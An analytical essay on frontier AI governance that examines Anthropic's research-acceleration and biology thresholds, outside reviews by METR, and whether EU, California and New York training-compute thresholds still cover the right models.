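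### How Anthropic came to meet its research threshold

The acceleration part of Anthropic's research threshold doesn't depend on any one model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the sequence of decisions from the company's August risk report to a stock-market filing in November. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

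The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone had to judge which side of the threshold the company was on, because a more careful reading of the same data could not have settled it.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A filing the next day said that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to the card's conclusion because METR had just estimated the acceleration at about 1.9.

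Deciding by expectation has an advantage because benchmark results show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had once failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and Anthropic stopped METR from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models.

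Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause development. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for threats. It also plans to attempt ambitious security projects and examine its models more systematically for misaligned behaviour. The policy sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that can withstand the strongest attackers, but says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Before February 2026, the company had promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

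### A biology threshold that became harder to judge

Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached the CB-1 threshold, so its hard decisions are about CB-2, which it reworded in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old text focused on helping moderately resourced teams that already had expert backing, while the new text requires that a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist throughout a weapon's development. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing the specialist would seem to fit the old description better than the new one.

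Mythos 5, released about two weeks later, was close to being such a model. Anthropic judged that it fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on the version it released generally.

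These decisions relied less and less on automated tests. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the decision depended heavily on trials with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 known to the reviewers dated from 28 May, before the release of Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by asking participants to work with it on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

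The estimated time saved rose by nearly 80% between the two models, but a team without the expertise to judge which plans would work still needs a specialist. The feasibility score measures something closer to what CB-2 describes, so Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 fell short looks reasonable. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that the company never said what result would have changed it. If the next model saves 25 days and scores 4 out of 10, nobody outside Anthropic will be able to tell whether that crosses the threshold.

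The dispute has affected safeguards less than one might expect. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both CB-1 and CB-2 risks for Mythos 5, even though it placed the model below CB-2. The post proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. Google DeepMind's tracked levels serve a similar purpose, and Anthropic says in its policy that earlier or more easily measured versions of its research threshold may make sense.

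### One threshold in three wordings

Suppose a company wants stronger security once its models can greatly speed up AI research. It could write the threshold in any of these ways:

| Wording | A model or company crosses the threshold when |
|---|---|
| Score | a model scores at least 80% on CORE-Bench Hard |
| Time horizon | a model has a 50% time horizon of at least five hours on METR's tasks, within METR's usual token and time limits |
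| Outcome | AI doubles the pace of AI progress |

A threshold based on a score is the easiest to enforce, because the company can't dispute that a model scoring 95% has passed 80%. But GPT-5.4 would have passed that threshold in one harness and stayed far below it in another, so the company would also have to name the harness. The benchmark was also saturated by the time researchers had repaired its faulty tasks. From then on, the rule would apply to almost every new frontier model, whether or not the model sped up research. The company could apply strong security to all of them or write a new rule while a finished model awaited release.

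Evaluators can replace the tasks used to measure a time horizon and still report the result in hours. Anthropic did something like this in 2024, when its policy referred to tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It replaced the placeholder tasks with others that it considered a better measure of the same range. However, the result still depends on which tasks are used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's old suite and 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, so the change of suite alone would have moved it past a five-hour threshold. Stating the token budget matters even more, because AISI's higher token limit raised the best models' 80% horizon on hacking tasks about sevenfold. Evaluators also could not have applied a 40-hour threshold in May 2026, when METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

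The outcome wording needs no change when a benchmark saturates or METR replaces its tasks, but Anthropic had to clarify it within six weeks of its first publication. Anthropic explained in April that readers could have taken compressing two years of progress into one to mean doubling researchers' productivity instead of doubling progress. Doubling progress takes far more than doubling productivity, so a company could cross the threshold much earlier under the productivity reading.

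Even with the threshold's meaning settled, Anthropic, METR, Cotra and Mowshowitz disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. Outcomes also take time to show up. If an index that normally rises by 15 points a year started rising by 30, the best model would be less than four points above the old trend after three months, which is within the margin of error that Epoch AI once gave for a single leading model. Uplift in biology is also hard to detect. The 2025 trial with novices was too small to show reliably whether AI had doubled their chances of success.

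A threshold defined by an outcome stays relevant longer than one defined by a test score, but it gives the company more discretion in judging whether a model has crossed it. A framework could combine the two by defining the danger as an outcome and using a score or time horizon, marked with its date, to set the burden of proof. Once a model passed the test, the company would treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise with other evidence. The score would still limit the company's discretion somewhat, and the company could replace the test without rewriting the threshold.

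### Keeping a threshold usable as tests change

Evaluators can convert a limit from an old test to a new one by running both on the same models, but the conversion can be rough. GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on METR's new suite than on its old one, while Opus 4.5's was only 11% longer. A five-hour limit on the old suite could therefore become anything from about 5.5 to 7.8 hours on the new one. To convert a limit well, evaluators need models close to it, and they have to run both tests before the old one saturates. This roughly doubles the cost of testing during the overlap.

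A safety margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. If it takes d months to test a model and install safeguards, and time horizons double every T months, the horizon will grow in the meantime by a factor of:

margin = 2^(d/T)

With a delay of six months and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin is a factor of about 3.2. A company that thought the danger began at 40 hours would have to act at about 12.6 hours, whereas with the earlier doubling time of seven months it could have waited until about 22. The margin needs updating whenever the pace changes, and a wide margin restricts models that are still harmless. It is also hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted in 2024 that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods.

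Companies could also agree in advance when to retire a test. For instance, once a leading model scored above 80%, a company would assume that leading models had crossed the threshold until it had a harder test for them. A low score by a weaker model would still count as evidence of safety. This rule would remove the temptation to rely on judgement alone for months, but it would cause false alarms whenever test makers fell behind, as they often do. After testing Mythos 5, METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone. A company that wrote its own replacement test would also have a reason to make it just hard enough for its newest model to fail, so someone else should write or approve it.

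Outside assessors can help with that, and with decisions that no test can settle, but so far they have worked largely on the companies' terms. Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1. It also had the power to veto the October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, now that Anthropic has promised greater access.

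Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public risk report omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. It is unclear whether the November decision meets the first condition, because it is based on future models and the rule refers to a model that has crossed the threshold. The policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic and lets the Trust request a review at any time.

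Outside review is also slow. METR published its view of the mid-July models on 5 November, almost 16 weeks later, which is long enough for time horizons to double at the current rate. Reviewers who worked inside the company from the start could report sooner, but they would need years of experience with such tests and no ties to the developer, and few people have both. Their conclusions would still be only advice, because under the current policy Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead despite a reviewer's objections.

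## Do legal thresholds based on training compute still pick out the right models?

Company safety frameworks set thresholds by what a model can do, but the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Once a model exceeds the legal threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

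### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can calculate training compute before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for a common type of language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, and accepts an error of up to 30%.

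The number is also hard to dispute, because an auditor can calculate it a second way from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If 10,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is detectable and chip manufacturing is highly concentrated, but that companies don't always track their exact compute.

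Compute also used to track ability closely. Pretraining loss falls predictably as compute grows, and until about 2023 most progress came from pretraining. Even so, the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

### What the three laws require

The EU's compute threshold is in Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's is in SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). New York's is in the RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*), which will take effect on 1 January 2027.

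| Law | Training compute above | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents within 15 days | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department, first due by 1 January 2027 |
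| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same, but report critical incidents within 72 hours | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |

In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Fines go up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

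The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A developer can contest this with evidence such as benchmark forecasts, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

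### More computation at use

A user can make a model more capable after training without adding to the training compute that the law counts. On AISI's hacking tasks, for example, a higher token limit raised the best models' 80% time horizon about sevenfold. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime bases duties on inference compute. It describes an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers once, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or make many attempts.

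That hundredfold saving is illustrative and probably too large for most work. MIRI found that a weaker model could not match the best ones even with much more inference compute. The saving is most plausible where a program can check each attempt, as with many cyberattacks.

### Reinforcement learning and copying

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total. But it adds ability at a different rate from pretraining compute, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on a capability index, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss.

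Small amounts of further training can also make a model more dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore fine-tune an open-weight model to be much better at hacking while staying far below that limit.

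A developer can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. The European Commission leaves the teacher's own training out of the student's total. It does count the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away, but this is comparatively small. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training on one, so if a teacher with 200 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, this adds 4 × 10^23 operations. If the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, its total is about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26 operations.

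According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models if the developer spent at least $5 million on distillation. The amended law has no such clause.

### Falling compute needs

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that better chips and better methods together multiply what a fixed training budget can achieve by about 3.8 each year. Cheaper chips don't affect the legal count, which measures operations rather than dollars. If chips deliver 49% more operations per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of three in its example of a normal year.

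At an illustrative rate of three:

operations needed after t years = operations needed today / 3^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. About five weeks later, a new model with that ability would fall below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If the yearly factor were 2.5, this would take two and a half years in total.

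The largest training runs keep growing. If they grow threefold a year, a record run of 10^25 operations would be one twenty-seventh the size of the largest run three years later. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations reflects the technology of 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

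A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a growing number of models well behind the leaders, while missing efficient new models as capable as those it used to cover. Changing the threshold to fix one problem makes the other worse. The EU defines the models it wants to cover by comparison with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But concern about a fixed danger, such as help with a known biological weapon, is a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, the threshold would have to fall from 10^25 to about 1.2 × 10^23 operations within four years to keep covering that capability. That is close to the figure the Commission uses for general-purpose models of any kind.

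The earlier result on narrowing gaps implies that developers with small budgets eventually gain these fixed abilities too. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. If that continues, they argue, regulation may need the cooperation of many more developers, or controls built into the hardware. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

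### Compute as a first filter

A compute threshold only has to identify which developers must look more closely at their models, so its defenders don't need to show that compute measures danger. *Beyond Training* still describes compute as a useful pre-screen. Suppose a threshold catches 30 models and only three are dangerous. The developers of the other 27 do some unnecessary testing, which is a modest burden compared with the benefit of finding the three.

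Missing a dangerous model is much worse than covering a harmless one, because the dangerous model's developer may never have to test it. A crude threshold therefore works best if lawmakers set it low, make it easy to exempt harmless models, and let regulators add models that fall below it. The EU law does all of this to some degree. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no procedure for adding a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it is. This gives developers more certainty, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses stays uncovered until the legislature changes the law.

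*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies most strongly to the two state laws. The EU can still cover capable models that fall below its threshold, but only if the Commission notices and designates them. The Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

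### Counting inference compute

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure of a model's performance should include inference. But a running total of a model's inference compute would mostly measure its popularity. A chatbot with 100 billion parameters that generated 10 trillion tokens a day would use about 2 × 10^24 operations a day and reach 10^25 in five days. If the same model carried out a cyberattack using 100 million tokens, the attack would take only about 2 × 10^19 operations.

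A limit on compute per task would target the danger more directly than a training threshold does, but an attacker could evade it by splitting one task into many small requests. Regulators would also have trouble counting operations on privately owned computers. Lawmakers could more easily require developers to test their models with large inference budgets, and training compute would still determine which models the law covers.

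### Developer size or spending

Whether New York's original law covered a developer depended partly on how much the developer spent on compute. An amendment signed in March replaced this with California's revenue test of $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and both states count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get below the threshold by splitting itself up. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a leading model and avoid the heavier duties.

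A spending test would catch that start-up, but it is harder to check. The original New York bill priced compute at average published cloud rates and left the developer to make a reasonable assessment of those rates. A fixed sum also buys more computation every year. If the price of an operation fell in line with Epoch AI's estimate for chips, $100 million would buy 2.2 times as many operations after two years.

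### Capability tests

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, and Article 51 already allows the Commission to use "indicators and benchmarks". Such tests would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. But their results depend on the harness and the token budget, and a developer that wanted a low score could make little effort to get the best out of its model. Regulators would need staff to repeat the tests, and new tests whenever models scored near the maximum on the old ones.

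SB 53 sets criteria for the new definitions that the state's Department of Technology recommends. Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, preferably before training, whether the law covers them, and the definitions should be simple and easy for outsiders to verify. Capability tests do badly on all these criteria. Measuring perplexity would give a result sooner than testing the finished model, but it would miss whatever reinforcement learning added later. Capability tests are better suited to a second stage, in which developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold must run them.

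### Regular updates

The European Commission is legally required to amend the EU threshold when technological progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. By May, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". The official text of 27 July still had 10^25, so enforcement began a week later with the original threshold.

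Frequent changes to a compute threshold make it harder for companies to plan training runs, and each review gives them another chance to lobby for one just above the training compute of their next model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a faster procedure for changing its threshold. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a new state body would have set the threshold from 2027.

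Lawmakers could instead write a yearly adjustment to the threshold into the law. It would not have to be exact. If they assumed that compute needs fell threefold a year and the true factor was 2.5, the threshold would be off by a factor of about two after four years, whereas a fixed threshold would be off by a factor of 39. They would still have to decide whether to lower the threshold each year to track a fixed level of danger, or raise it to track the leading models.
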